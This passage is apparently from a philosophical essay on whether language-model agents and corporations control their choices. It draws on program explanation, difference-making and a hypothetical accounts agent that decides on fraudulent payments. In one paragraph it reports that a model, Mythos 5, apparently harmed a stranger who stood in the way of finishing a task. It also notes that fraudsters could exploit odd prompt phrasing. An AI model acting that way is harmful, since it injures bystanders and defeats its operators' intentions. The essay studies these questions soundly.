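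| Agent | Fraudulent, usual labels | Genuine, usual labels | Fraudulent, new labels | Genuine, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 98% | 3% | 95% | 5% |
| Patchy | 98% | 3% | 52% | 48% |
| Label-driven | 97% | 96% | 4% | 3% |

The label-driven agent has no control over its payments in any useful sense, because its rate of holds moves by 93 points when the labels change but only one point when the evidence does. The small Llama model in Oh and Demberg's tests lacked control in much the same way while its options carried letter labels, since it nearly always chose "(B)" regardless of who would die.

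The steady agent is also sensitive to the labels, so by the argument from sensitivity it lacks control. But the evidence still shifts its choices by 90 points or more under either set of labels. Its control is slightly worse under the new labels, as a clerk's is when he is tired at the end of the day. We would still hold the clerk responsible for his work if he made two or three more mistakes in every hundred at that hour.

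An excuse for a single act makes sense for the patchy agent. Under the usual labels it performs as well as the steady agent, and its employer could fairly hold it to account for what it does. Under the new labels, the evidence makes a difference of only four points. Todd and Tognazzini describe a similar case, in which Tony slaps you to amuse his friend. He can recognise anybody else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he cannot recognise yours. He is responsive enough to reasons in general to meet Fischer and Ravizza's standard, yet it seems wrong to blame him for slapping you, though he would deserve blame for slapping someone else. Todd and Tognazzini consider adding a requirement that the agent be able to recognise the actual reason against the act. With that addition, the patchy agent has an excuse for a payment it made under the new labels, but not for its other payments,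 and whoever changed the labels may bear some responsibility.

These comparisons test judgement and control together, because they relate the evidence the agent receives to the command it issues. One has to read the agent's notes to see which of the two failed.

As with chance, a given shift matters less when the choice is close. If rewording a dilemma that divides thoughtful people changes how often an agent picks one option by twenty percentage points, the agent may still have a good deal of control, but the same shift on an obvious fraud would be serious. Frequency also matters, but a low average can mislead when someone else writes part of the prompt. If odd phrasing causes an agent to make a mistake on one in a thousand ordinary invoices, a fraudster who discovers the phrasing can put it in every invoice he sends. People can be exploited in the same way, and we usually excuse the victim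 only if the trick was a good one.

There is no exact threshold here either, but a reasonable working rule is that an agent lacks control over a kind of choice, in a kind of setting, if irrelevant features influence it about as much as reasons do even in clear cases, or if strong reasons hardly influence it at all. If neither condition holds, its control is only reduced. The measured effects of wording on current models are mostly too small to show a lack of control by this rule, at least for choices where one option is plainly better. The argument from sensitivity therefore fails as a general argument against language-model agents, though it succeeds against some agents in some settings.

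By the same rule, Mythos 5 had some control in the replays over whether to obey an instruction, but apparently very little over whether to harm a stranger who was in the way of its finishing a task. This is worrying, but it weakens the case for blaming the model, because List and Pettit's condition requires the control to act on judgements of value in the situation at hand. People who lack that control are often to blame for having lost it, as a drunk driver who can't brake in time is to blame for choosing to drink. That reasoning doesn't extend to Mythos 5, which did not choose the training that Järviniemi and colleagues suspect made it this way.

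## Program explanation and the control of group agents

Chance, irrelevant cues and the parts that make up an agent might each take a choice out of the agent's control. A company acts only through people, and those people make up their own minds, so there may seem to be nothing left for the company itself to control. Pettit answered this objection in "Responsibility Incorporated" with an idea that he and Frank Jackson had developed for another purpose in a 1990 article, "Program Explanation: A General Perspective". There they asked how a temperature, a belief or an interest rate can explain anything if particles cause everything that happens.

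### Why only basic physics seemed to explain anything

Jackson and Pettit start from three assumptions, each of which looks harmless on its own. The first is that a causal explanation has to cite a property that is causally relevant to the effect. The second is that a property is causally relevant if it is efficacious, meaning that it helps produce the effect. The third is that no other properties are causally relevant.

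The trouble comes from their test for when a property is not efficacious. Suppose water boils in a sealed flask and the flask cracks, because a fast-moving molecule hit the glass and broke a bond in it. The water's temperature was not efficacious if three things are true:

1. The temperature could be efficacious only if some other property, here the molecule's momentum, was efficacious.
2. The temperature did not produce the momentum, which then went on to crack the glass. They are not successive links in a chain.
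3. The temperature did not combine with the momentum to crack the glass, as two people combine to push a car.

All three seem to be true. Temperature is a statistic about the motion of all the molecules, and an average doesn't hit anything.

The same test then applies to the molecule, whose behaviour depends on the properties of its atoms and of their parts. It continues down to the properties of basic physics, or without end if there is no most basic level. On these assumptions, a biologist who cites a gene fails to give a causal explanation, and so does an economist who cites an interest rate or a friend who says you left the party because you were bored. Jackson and Pettit avoid this result by giving up the last assumption. They argue that a property can be relevant to an effect without helping to produce it.

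### The peg, the flask and the uranium

A square peg with sides of 5 cm will not go into a round hole 5 cm across, because each corner sticks out by about a centimetre. On each try, one patch of the peg presses on one patch of the board, and the rigidity of those two patches stops the peg. If you turn the peg by ten degrees and try again, different patches meet and the peg still stops. The peg's squareness ensures that some patch of peg will meet some patch of board, although the squareness itself does not press on anything.

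Likewise, if the molecule that broke the flask had been moving more slowly, another would soon have hit the glass hard enough to break it. Jackson and Pettit call explanations that cite the boiling or the squareness "program explanations", by analogy with software. A program can ensure that a till prints a receipt, although the circuits and the printer do the printing.

Their uranium example adds chance. A lump of uranium gives off radiation because some of its atoms are decaying. If those atoms had stayed intact and others had decayed instead, the lump would still have given off radiation. According to standard quantum theory, nothing about an atom beforehand determines whether it will decay in the next second. So the higher-level explanation, that some atoms are decaying, is still a good one even though the lower level is random.

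Jackson and Pettit also allow a programming property to make it only "suitably probable", rather than certain, that a lower-level cause of the right kind will occur. That probability can vary widely. In a gram of uranium-238, about 12,400 atoms decay every second, so a gram is almost certain to emit some radiation in the next second. With a millionth of a gram, the chance is only about 1.2%, and it would be an exaggeration to say that the uranium programs for radiation in that second.

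In 2007 Pettit set out three facts that have to hold when a higher-level state programs for an effect. For the flask they are:

1. Many different arrangements of molecules could realize the water's boiling.
2. Whichever arrangement realizes it, that arrangement is almost certain to include a molecule with the position and momentum needed to break the glass.
3. The actual arrangement does include such a molecule, and that molecule breaks the glass.

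The third fact is easy to overlook. If somebody smashes the flask with a hammer just before the water would have cracked it, the first two still hold, but the boiling does not explain the broken glass.

### The argument against group control

*Do group agents have free will?* (List, 2023) describes a company board that has to decide whether to install a safety device. The members agree that the firm should install it if and only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the firm can afford it. The opinions of a three-member board might be as follows.

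| | Serious danger? | Effective device? | Bearable cost? | Install it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the three questions separately and lets the conclusion follow, the firm decides to install the device, although nobody on the board thinks it should. The purchasing manager then sends the order. List uses the example to show that a group's judgement need not be a simple summary of its members' judgements. The example also makes the question of control more pressing, since the manager is carrying out a judgement that no board member holds.

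Pettit states the argument against group control roughly as follows:

1. Individuals do whatever a group does. The firm orders the device only because the manager sends the order.
2. Those individuals control what they do. The manager could refuse.
3. One and the same action cannot be under the reason-sensitive control of both a group and an individual.
4. So the group does not control what it does.

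Pettit accepts the first two premises and rejects the third. Denying the second would also have escaped the argument, but it would treat the members as cogs and excuse everybody who ever carried out a company's orders. The boiling water and the molecule are both relevant to the same crack, the water as its programming cause and the molecule as its implementing cause. Pettit thinks that a group and its member can be related to an action in the same way. The firm's procedures, job descriptions and deputies make it very likely that some people will carry out the board's decision, in his words "maybe these or maybe those", while the manager controls whether she is the one who does it.

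The firm's control over the action matters for responsibility only if it responds to reasons. In this case it does, because if a new quotation had persuaded the board that the cost was too high, neither the manager nor anyone else would have sent the order.

#### What the backups add

Suppose the manager carries out the board's decisions nine times in ten, and two equally reliable deputies would step in, one after the other, if she refused. If the three refuse independently, only one decision in a thousand goes undone, even though each of them is free to refuse every time. But people who work together often refuse for the same reason. If whatever makes the manager refuse would make both deputies refuse too, one decision in ten still goes undone. A firm therefore has less control over its staff when it wants something they would all find repugnant.

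A group does not control an action just because a second member would do it if the first did not. Two clerks might each plan to steal the petty cash, neither knowing about the other. If one loses his nerve, the other will take the money, so the theft is almost certain. The firm does not control the theft, because its judgements do not influence either clerk. The firm controls an action only if its judgement is what would lead each member who might perform it to do so.

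#### How responsibility divides

On Pettit's account, the group is fit to be held responsible for ensuring that some member acts, and the member who acts is fit to be held responsible for being the one who does so. Suppose the same board decides a year later to switch off a safety alarm because it slows production, and a worker loses a finger.

| What happens | The site manager | Her deputy | The firm |
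|---|---|---|---|
| The manager switches off the alarm | Is responsible for doing it | Is not responsible | Is responsible for ensuring that somebody would |
| The manager refuses and the deputy does it | Is not responsible | Is responsible for doing it | Is responsible, as before |
| The manager does it with no way of knowing that the alarm protects anyone | Has an excuse | Is not responsible | Is responsible, as before |

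These shares do not have to add up to a fixed total. Blaming the firm does not reduce the manager's blame in the first row, and her excuse in the third row does not excuse the firm. The board members may also be to blame for their votes, and whoever designed the firm's procedures may be to blame for those procedures.

Programming for an outcome is weaker than controlling it, as the *Herald of Free Enterprise* shows. The ferry sailed with its bow doors open because the crewman who should have closed them was asleep and the captain could not see them from the bridge. The official inquiry found that the company's ships had gone to sea with doors open at least five times before, so another crew would probably have made the mistake eventually if this one had not. The company's slack procedures programmed for an open-door sailing much as boiling water programs for a crack. But the company had not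 judged that its ships should sail with their doors open. The evidence that it had control is that it could have acted on good reasons to change its procedures, such as those behind the captains' request for warning lights on the bridge, which managers dismissed.

### Szigeti's dilemma

In *Collective Responsibility and Group-Control*, Szigeti argues that what Pettit describes is too weak to count as control. For Szigeti, an agent controls an outcome when it is up to the agent whether the outcome happens, and he thinks this requires causal influence. Jackson and Pettit admit that a programming property does not itself produce the effect. Citing it provides information about how things might have gone, for instance that another molecule would have broken the glass if this one had not. Szigeti thinks such information is irrelevant to whether a group is to blame.

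He compares a group's program to a criminal profile. People who fit a certain profile may be so likely to commit a certain crime that if one of them doesn't commit it, another very probably will. The profile then programs for the crime, but blaming it would be a category mistake because it is only a statistic.

That is true, but Pettit's account does not imply that anyone should blame a profile. He uses programming to answer one objection to group responsibility, and he also requires the group to be an agent that makes judgements of value. Szigeti anticipates this reply and calls it circular, because a group needs control over its members before it can count as an agent. However, the two cases also differ in a way that does not depend on agency. If the board changes its judgement, its managers act differently, but rewriting a criminologist's profile does not change what criminals do. Poverty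 would be a fairer comparison than a profile, since reducing poverty might reduce crime. Poverty still isn't to blame for anything, because it cannot judge what is right or respond to a reason.

Szigeti also denies that the program ensures that a backup will act. If one member refuses and another steps in, the second chooses freely, so in his view the program "merely predicts" that somebody will act. He is right that there is no guarantee, but Jackson and Pettit require only a suitable probability, and one can make an action likely by giving people reasons for it while leaving them free to choose. For example, a hospital that keeps a second surgeon on call helps ensure that its patients get their operations, even though the second surgeon comes in by choice.

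Szigeti argues that appealing to the group's instructions only moves the problem back a stage, because members issue the instructions too. But when the board decided about the safety device, whoever announced the result would have announced the same one, because it followed from the votes and the agreed procedure. So the program account applies to the instruction as well as to the act that carries it out, and at both stages the decision differs from what each board member thinks the firm should do.

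These replies credit the board's judgement with some causal influence, and Szigeti argues that this creates a new difficulty. On one popular view, a cause makes a difference, meaning that the effect happens with it and would not have happened without it. The board's decision made a difference to whether the alarm was off, but the manager's action did not, because her deputy would have switched it off if she had refused. If control requires making a difference, the firm has control only because the manager has lost hers, and Pettit wanted her to keep it. If the outcome instead depends on the firm and on its members in exactly the same way, Szigeti argues, the firm's causal power is nothing beyond its members' power, and there is no basis for holding the firm responsible separately.

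Pettit's distinction between group and member offers a way out of this dilemma. The board's decision makes a difference to whether somebody switches off the alarm, and the manager's choice makes a difference to whether she does. These are different facts, so the first can depend on the firm and the second on the manager without competition.

The injured worker's case is harder to fit in. Because the deputy was ready to act, the manager's choice made no difference to whether the worker lost a finger. But we do not usually accept that as an excuse. A soldier in a firing squad of eight is still to blame for the prisoner's death, even though the other seven would have killed the prisoner anyway. So a person can be responsible for an outcome that would have happened without them.

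### Relevance without causal work

Other critics object to program explanation itself, whether or not it concerns groups. Jaegwon Kim, who is known for arguing that physical causes leave nothing for separate mental causes to bring about, held that a programming property has only informational relevance. If you learn that the water was boiling, you learn something about what cracked the flask. But people can learn about causes from things that are not causes, as when they predict a storm from a falling barometer.

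Boiling differs from the barometer reading because cooling the water saves the flask, while forcing the barometer's needle back up does not stop the storm. You can cool the water only by slowing its molecules, so Kim could still say that the molecules do all the causing. Jackson and Pettit would agree, but they would deny that a property connected to an effect in this way is merely a sign of it.

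Kim's standard applies to people as well as companies. If a property is relevant only when it does physical work, people's judgements can affect what they do only if those judgements are nothing more than physical states. For this reason, Kim hoped to reduce many mental states to physical ones. By this standard, anyone who thinks the reduction fails would have to conclude that people lack control too, so Kim's argument gives no special reason to doubt the control of groups.

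Boström, Leonhard and Steinmetz (2016), in *Playing Pong with the Mind?*, try to show that the program model does count mere accompaniments as causes. In the early computer game Pong, players use paddles to knock a ball back and forth across a screen. One picture on a screen cannot knock another away, although the ball seems to turn back because it hits the paddle. Boström and colleagues argue that the model implies that there is causation in the game even where the relation between two events is intuitively a by-product of something else. They conclude that the model is not a reliable guide to real causes, in the mind or anywhere else.

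Pettit's third fact seems to block the most obvious version of this objection. The actual realizer of the programming state has to include whatever produces the effect. The game's circuits make the ball turn back, and they would do so even with the screen switched off, so the patches of light on the screen are not the cause. If "the ball hits the paddle" instead describes a state of the circuits, that state includes a cause of the bounce, and it seems right to call the hit relevant. Before crediting a higher-level state with an effect, one therefore has to check what realizes it and whether that realizer produces the effect.

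Sven Walter's 2005 objection is more damaging. He thinks the best way to make program explanation precise is to say that the effect would have been the same however the higher-level property had been realized. He argues that this invariance is neither necessary nor sufficient for causal relevance.

An old example from the philosophy of explanation shows why invariance might not be sufficient for an explanation. A magician casts a spell on some table salt, and the salt dissolves in water. Enchanted salt dissolves whichever wand the magician used, but the spell has nothing to do with why it dissolves. Invariance does not look strictly necessary either. The molecules in boiling water may have some very unusual arrangement in which none hits the glass hard enough to crack it, but boiling would still explain why flasks ordinarily crack.

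The freakish arrangement is not a problem for Pettit, because he requires only that a suitable molecule be almost certain to be present. The salt example does show a gap, which can be closed by adding that the effect would be absent, or at least much less likely, without the higher-level property. The spell fails this requirement because ordinary salt dissolves too, but boiling meets it because cool water does not crack flasks. Pettit's three facts do not include the requirement, but List and Peter Menzies later built it into their account of higher-level causes.

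Cynthia and Graham Macdonald want to give higher-level states a larger causal role than Jackson and Pettit do. Their chapter "Beyond Program Explanation" appears in *Common minds*, a collection on Pettit's philosophy edited by Brennan and others, which also includes Pettit's "Joining the Dots". In their work on mental causation, the Macdonalds argue that a single event can be an instance of both a mental property and a physical property, much as a patch of paint can be an instance of both red and scarlet. If so, the mental instance does causal work, because it is the same thing as the physical instance. There would then be no need for a second kind of relevance that involves no causal work.

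Defenders of the program model can reply that the original question was about properties. Fred Dretske imagined a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. Her singing the note and her singing a word with a certain meaning are one event, but the glass breaks because of the pitch and loudness, not the meaning. So even if the Macdonalds are right about instances, one still has to explain which properties of an event matter to its effects. Their view would help Pettit against Szigeti up to a point. If the firm's placing the order and the manager's sending it are the same event, the firm's act has all the causal power of hers. But it would not follow that the firm's judgement explains the order, since she might have sent it for her own reasons.

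### Hess on corporate mechanisms

A company might also have control because it responds to reasons, in roughly the sense that Fischer and Ravizza apply to people. Hess (2014) defends this view in *The free will of corporations (and other collectives)* against the objection that corporations are puppets controlled by others. Hess argues that a corporation has its own beliefs and desires, and that it acts freely and is morally responsible when it acts from these and from its own reasons-responsive mechanisms.

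Hess requires only that members would not have acted as they did if the corporation had lacked its commitments. They do not have to intend to act on those commitments, or even know that they are doing so. This requirement helps with the worry that the purchasing manager might have acted for reasons of her own, because it concerns what she would have done if the firm had decided differently, whereas Pettit's backups concern what other people would do if she refused to send the order. The two thieving clerks fail Hess's requirement, because each would have stolen the money whatever the firm's commitments.

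Hess describes how a company might respond to the discovery that its new practices damage the environment. Some employees might notice the damage and deliberately change what they and their colleagues do, guided at least partly by the company's existing commitments. If an employee notices the damage but does nothing, the employee has discovered it but the company has not. The company can also respond without anyone planning the response. Records of the damage build up in its files, various costs accumulate, different members react piecemeal, and over time the company resumes its habit of good environmental practice.

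The second route is a doubtful case of control in List and Pettit's sense. A company that gradually stops polluting because fines and complaints are getting expensive may be responding only to the expense. It would then resemble the housebound Fred, because it responds to one kind of reason and perhaps not to others. To find out, one would have to see whether it also reduces damage that costs it nothing. List and Pettit also require the agent to act on judgements of value, and a habit nobody chose may not express one. Hess thinks their account is too narrow here, because companies rely on specialists whose separate contributions add up to decisions that nobody made as a whole.

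The puppet objection succeeds in one kind of case, where somebody imposes a belief on a company in violation of its existing commitments. Hess would not count this as the company's own belief, and compares the situation to brainwashing or hypnosis. Hess thinks it would be extremely unusual, since even a new chief executive normally changes a company gradually and has to negotiate with its existing structures. Hess and Pettit agree that members also stay responsible for what they contribute.

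List regards Hess's article as the most thorough defence of corporate free will he knows of, but thinks it leaves out the possibility of doing otherwise. List also requires an agent's intentions to cause its actions. This is stricter than anything in Pettit's reply to the argument against group control, because Jackson and Pettit accept that a programming property does not itself produce its effect.

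## Difference-making: a stricter test of higher-level causes

When List requires an agent's intentions to cause its actions, he does not mean that they have to push anything. He means that they have to make a difference. The definition comes from List and Menzies (2009), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*. One property makes a difference to another if two things are true:

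1. In every relevantly similar situation where the first property is present, the second is present too.
2. In every relevantly similar situation where the first property is absent, the second is absent too.

We can call the accounts agent cautious when it has judged that a payment should wait. Its caution makes a difference to a hold if, in every similar situation, the agent would hold the payment when it was cautious and release it when it was not.

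Kim held that mental causation must involve production, which he thought stronger than this kind of dependence. List and Menzies reply that nobody has clearly explained what production is. On one proposal, a cause produces its effect if the effect would follow from it across a wide range of circumstances. But if a man took a contraceptive pill, the pill would then count as a cause of his not getting pregnant. The second clause of the difference-making test rules out the pill as a cause, as it does the magician's spell on the salt.

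### Yablo's pigeon

List and Menzies want the two clauses to capture Stephen Yablo's idea that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, with enough detail to account for it and no more. In Yablo's 1992 example, a pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck at red things of any shade and at nothing else. She sees a crimson target and pecks. The target's being red passes both clauses. Its being crimson fails the second, because she would also have pecked at a scarlet one. Its being coloured fails the first, because she would have ignored a blue one.

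The same reasoning applies to drug doses. If 150 mg or more cures an illness and smaller doses do not, a patient who took 150 mg recovered because the dose was at least 150 mg. "Exactly 150 mg" is too narrow a description of the cause, since 200 mg would also have worked, and "more than 50 mg" is too broad, since 100 mg would not have.

Philosophers disagree about whether causes must be proportional to their effects. According to The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), Yablo thought it false that the target's exact shade caused Sophie to peck. Fang and Zhang (2024), in *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation*, treat proportionality only as a virtue of explanations, which other virtues sometimes outweigh. McDonnell (2017), in *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality*, calls the requirement a bug. Fang and Zhang's milder view is enough for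 questions about control, because if an agent's caution makes a difference to what it does, it hardly matters whether we may also call something more detailed a cause.

In *My brain made me do it*, List and Menzies (2017) apply the idea to minds and brains. At Caltech, Richard Andersen and colleagues recorded neurons in monkeys reaching for one of eight targets. A program that read average firing rates predicted the target 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Many different patterns of firing give the same average, so an intention to reach for a particular piece of fruit has many possible realizers. If the neurons had fired in a slightly different order, the monkey would still have reached for the fruit. The exact pattern therefore fails the second clause, as crimson does, while the intention passes both. List and Menzies use this reasoning against people who think that "my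 brain made me do it" rules out free will.

The accounts agent has the same weights when it holds a payment as when it releases one, so its weights cannot make the difference between the two. The matching excuse for a machine, that its weights made it do it, therefore fails.

### Pettit's comparison

In *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem* (2017), Pettit compares this account with his own. Roughly, a property programs for an effect if its actual realizer brings the effect about and any other possible realizer would have done so too. The property makes a difference if its absence also programs for the absence of the effect.

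The crimson of Sophie's target programs for her pecking but does not make the difference to it. The stuck accounts agent is more worrying because its caution programs for a hold about as well as any state could, and so does its lack of caution. Control in List and Pettit's sense therefore needs the second clause as well. Pettit's 2007 defence of group agents also required the group's control to be sensitive to reasons, which served as a substitute for that clause.

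The second clause can be too strict when there is a backup, like the deputy who was ready to switch off the alarm. List and Menzies set such cases aside. If the bank would have blocked the payment anyway, the natural solution is to apply the test to the agent's command, since the agent's caution did make a difference to the command.

### When the realizer matters

Suppose an accounts agent uses greedy decoding, so chance plays no part. It writes "probably fraudulent" in its notes and holds the payment. Those words and the internal activity that goes with them realize its caution. It could have expressed the same judgement by writing "this looks like a scam". In all three rows of the table, the agent releases the payment when it is not cautious.

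| How the agent behaves when cautious | Does its caution make a difference? | Do the exact words make a difference? | Does its caution program for a hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It holds whichever words it uses, and could easily have used others | Yes | No | Yes |
| It holds only if it writes "fraudulent", and would use other words only in remote situations | Yes | Yes | No |
| It holds only if it writes "fraudulent", and could easily have used other words | No | Yes | No |

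In the first row, the link between caution and the hold is *realization-insensitive*, because it survives a change of realizer. The exact words that realize caution fail the second clause, so caution is the difference-maker and the words are not. This reverses the usual worry that lower-level causes leave higher-level ones with no causal role.

In the middle row, the link is *realization-sensitive*, yet caution still passes both clauses. The first clause covers only relevantly similar situations, and in all of those the agent's caution takes the form of the word "fraudulent". List and Menzies prove that a higher-level state and its realizer both make a difference if and only if three conditions hold:

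- The effect is present in all the closest situations where the higher-level state is present.
- The effect is absent in all the closest situations where the higher-level state is absent.
- Among the closest situations that lack the actual realizer, the effect is absent in any where the higher-level state remains.

So a sensitive higher-level cause can still be a cause. Its sensitivity only means that it isn't the cause instead of its realizer, and control doesn't require it to be.

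Program explanation is stricter here because Pettit's definition covers every possible realizer. If even one possible form of caution leads to a release, caution does not program for a hold. His definition also implies that every difference-maker programs for its effect. He would therefore have to either deny that caution makes a difference in the middle row or count only the realizers that occur in relevantly similar situations.

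List and Menzies would probably hesitate over the middle row too. They think people expect causes to keep working when conditions change a little, and they illustrate this with two examples from David Lewis. A shot at point-blank range would kill the victim in almost any circumstances. But suppose Lewis's letter of recommendation gets one candidate a job, so another candidate moves to a distant city, marries and has descendants, one of whom eventually dies. That descendant would never have lived, or died, without the letter, but few people would say the letter caused the death. If an agent's good judgement works only through one word, the connection between its judgement and its choice is much too fragile for an employer to rely on.

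### Which situations count as similar

Both clauses depend on which situations are relevantly similar, and Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, raises two objections about this. In the first, scientists put a crimson disk and a blue disk in a box, take one out at random and show it to Sophie. It is the crimson one, and she pecks. Had it not been crimson it would have been blue, and she would not have pecked. The exact shade therefore passes both clauses, although she would have pecked at any red disk. (The link between redness and pecking even counts as realization-sensitive by the letter of the definition, because none of the closest situations without the crimson disk contains a red one.)

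A company could make the same mistake about its accounts agent. Suppose it keeps two versions of the system prompt, one careful and one relaxed. Without the exact words of the careful version, the agent would have received the relaxed one and paid the thief. Those words then count as a difference-maker even if any other careful wording would have worked as well. Jäger's remedy, drawn from Yablo, is to ask what would happen if the higher-level state stayed the same and only its realizer changed. For Sophie that means a scarlet disk, and for the company it means a third prompt that asks for the same care in different words. In Jäger's version of the theory, a state and its realizer can never both make the difference, so only the words would count as the difference-maker in the middle row of the table.

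The other objection is that List and Menzies never explain how wide the range of similar situations should be. A man's intention to wave for a taxi makes a difference to his waving if the range is narrow, but it fails the first clause if the range includes situations in which he suddenly feels weak or a friend distracts him. List and Menzies accept that the range varies with context and from one science to another. That may be a weakness in a general theory of causation, but when we ask whether an agent controls its choices, we usually have a range in mind. For the accounts agent, the range should cover the situations the agent is likely to meet at work, with whatever wordings its colleagues, suppliers and fraudsters might use.

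### List's test of causal control

List turns difference-making into a test for AI systems. His first example is a person who raises an arm to vote "yes" in a committee. The intention to vote "yes" makes the difference if the arm would have stayed down without it and would go up with it in other similar circumstances. For an AI system, the question is which variables its actions systematically change with. The system has causal control if its goals or its representations of the world sometimes explain its actions better than low-level states do, such as those of the underlying algorithm. It lacks control if the best explanation always cites low-level states. By "better" List means truer to the evidence, more informative or simpler.

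The accounts agent can pass this test. If a colleague tells it that a supplier has really changed banks, its representation of the invoice changes, and so does the command it issues. An engineer would struggle to work out which individual weights to change to get the same result.

The agent's caution affects its command through the gap between the scores for "hold" and "release", much as an intention raises an arm through a nerve signal. A critic might propose the gap as a better variable because it fixes the probability of each command exactly, but the gap's role as an intermediate step doesn't count against caution as a cause.

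The test is more lenient than List and Pettit's control condition. Suppose the agent's commands depend entirely on its aim of emptying the queue by five o'clock, and not at all on its opinion that an invoice is fraudulent. The agent would pass List's test, because a goal makes the difference, but it would not be choosing on the basis of its judgements of value. List intends the test as part of an account of free will and says that responsibility requires more.

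The word "sometimes" also makes the test easy to pass. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports that the philosopher Frank Martela examined two agents built on language models and concluded that generative AI meets all three conditions for free will, including control. That conclusion could be correct about how the agents usually behave without establishing how often a different random draw or prompt wording would break the link between their goals and their actions.

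### A version for choices that involve chance

List and Menzies limit their account to causes that leave nothing to chance. They say that it would be straightforward to extend difference-making to probabilities, but they do not do so. Pettit's 2017 definitions also leave chance out, although he and Jackson had earlier allowed effects that were only suitably probable. An agent that samples its commands needs a version with probabilities. The following one is an extension of the two accounts, and neither contains it:

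- A state *programs* for an effect if the effect is highly probable whichever realizer the state has.
- A state *makes a difference* to an effect if, in addition, the effect is improbable whenever the state is absent, whatever realizes its absence.

Fang and Zhang propose a stricter condition for proportional causes, which is that the effect must have exactly the same probability whichever realizer occurs. They prefer the broadest description that meets this condition. They adapt the idea from a machine-learning method that might, for example, group together all the pixel patterns that give a self-driving car the same chance of stopping. One such group might be the images with a red light.

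Requiring exactly equal rates would be too strict for the accounts agent, which might place a hold 98% of the time with one wording and 97% with another. The Brains Blog's *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* compares ignoring such small differences to lossy compression, which shrinks a file by discarding detail that hardly matters.

Suppose an agent holds a doubtful payment 98% of the time when it is cautious and 10% of the time when it is not, and that these rates stay the same over any large set of seeds and under every reasonable wording. Its caution then programs for a hold. It also makes a difference, because it raises the rate of holds by 88 percentage points, and describing the agent's wording in more detail would not improve a forecast of what it will do.

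Now suppose that a paraphrase lowers the 98% to 40% and changes nothing else.

| | Holds when cautious | Holds when not cautious | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual wording | 98% | 10% | 88 points |
| Paraphrase | 40% | 10% | 30 points |

Under the paraphrase, the agent usually pays an invoice it has just judged should wait. Caution still raises the chance of a hold from 10% to 40%, so it has some influence, but it does not program for a hold across both wordings. Only the narrower state of caution under the usual wording programs for a hold.

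Averaging over the two wordings can hide the problem. If they are equally common, the cautious agent holds 69% of payments, still 59 points more than when it is not cautious. Fang and Zhang discuss an example from Larry Shapiro and Elliott Sober in which half of a state's realizers give an effect a 30% chance and half give it a 90% chance, for an average of 60%. If the contrasting state also averages 60%, the higher-level state appears to make no difference, although its realizers matter a great deal.

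The paraphrase might also have changed the agent's judgement. Suppose experimenters measure only the final commands and find the rate of holds has fallen from 98% to 40%. If the agent still holds 98% of payments when cautious and 10% when not, it must have been cautious on about 34% of runs, since 0.34 × 98% + 0.66 × 10% is about 40%. Caution would then be as good a cause of holds as before, and the paraphrase would have damaged the agent's judgement rather than its control.

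### Seeds and wordings

The results of the two accounts depend on whether a change of seed counts as a change in the realizer of the agent's caution or as a change in the agent's circumstances.

If the seed counts as a circumstance, we can compare what the agent would do with the same random number if it were cautious and if it were not. When "hold" is assigned the first part of the range from 0 to 1, the cautious agent holds the payment if the number is below 0.98, and the incautious agent holds it if the number is below 0.10.

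| Random number | Cautious | Not cautious | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Hold | Hold | 10% |
| From 0.10 up to 0.98 | Hold | Release | 88% |
| 0.98 or above | Release | Release | 2% |

With the draw fixed, caution makes a difference in List and Menzies's original, non-probabilistic sense on 88% of draws. Under the paraphrase, it does so on 30%. It would be odd to say that the agent controls 88 of its 98 holds but not the other ten, so the change in the odds is still the better measure of its control.

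If the seed is instead part of the realizer, then 2% of the ways of being cautious lead to a release. Caution does not program for a hold by Pettit's definition, and hardly any judgement could program for anything in a system that samples. List's account of levels seems to point this way, because its lower level includes the random-number generator. But the generator's position does nothing to make it true that the agent has judged the invoice fraudulent, and it affects the command only after the model has computed its scores. For the command, at least, the seed is better treated as a circumstance. (Draws made while the agent was writing its notes are different, since they can change the words that express its judgement, or the judgement itself.)

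Wording is harder to classify because a prompt contains several kinds of text. Replacing "probably fraudulent" with "this looks like a scam" in the agent's own notes changes the realizer of its caution. Relabeling the two commands A and B looks like a change of circumstances, since the labels aren't part of the judgement. The distinction is not sharp, because the model processes all the text together and new labels may slightly change the internal activity that realizes its caution.

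On Pettit's account, the significance of the fall to 40% depends on which kind of change produced it. If rewording the notes did, caution does not program for a hold, and the agent's choice depended largely on the particular wording. If relabelling the commands did, caution may still program for a hold under the usual labels, just as boiling water can crack a glass flask but not a steel one. The agent would then have control under some labels but not others, and its employer could keep to the labels that work.

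The classification matters less for List and Menzies, because they treat a change of realizer as one kind of change in background conditions. Their verdict depends on whether the reworded situation is relevantly similar to the actual one. The agent's caution can still count as a cause of its holds if no supplier would ever use the paraphrase, but not if suppliers write that way every week.

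## The persona as a cause of what a model does

The accounts agent's caution is a state it is in on one occasion. Its employer would also like to know whether something more lasting lies behind it, so that an agent that held this doubtful invoice will probably hold the next one. With a human bookkeeper we would cite her character. With a language-model agent we would cite its persona, but people use that word for three different things:

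- The *assistant character* is the default that developers train into a model. Every conversation starts with it unless the prompt changes it.
- An *assigned role* is a part that the system prompt gives the model, such as that of a scrupulous bookkeeper.
- A *displayed character* is what a reader would infer from one conversation. It may match the assistant character or the assigned role, and it may change halfway through.

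A displayed character is, by itself, only a description of outputs. If we call the agent scrupulous because it has held forty doubtful invoices, saying that it held the forty-first because it is scrupulous explains nothing unless something inside the model caused all forty-one decisions. An assigned role is a piece of text, which the model may follow or lose track of. Training produces the assistant character by changing the model's weights, but that alone doesn't show that the model has any internal state corresponding to a trait such as honesty.

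### Role-play and persona selection

Much of the later work starts from *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023). In its account, if the text a model has to continue begins by describing a helpful assistant, the most likely continuation is what such an assistant would write, so the model plays that part. Shanahan and colleagues think the comparison with an actor is slightly misleading, because an actor studies one character in advance, whereas a model keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far. That range narrows as the conversation goes on.

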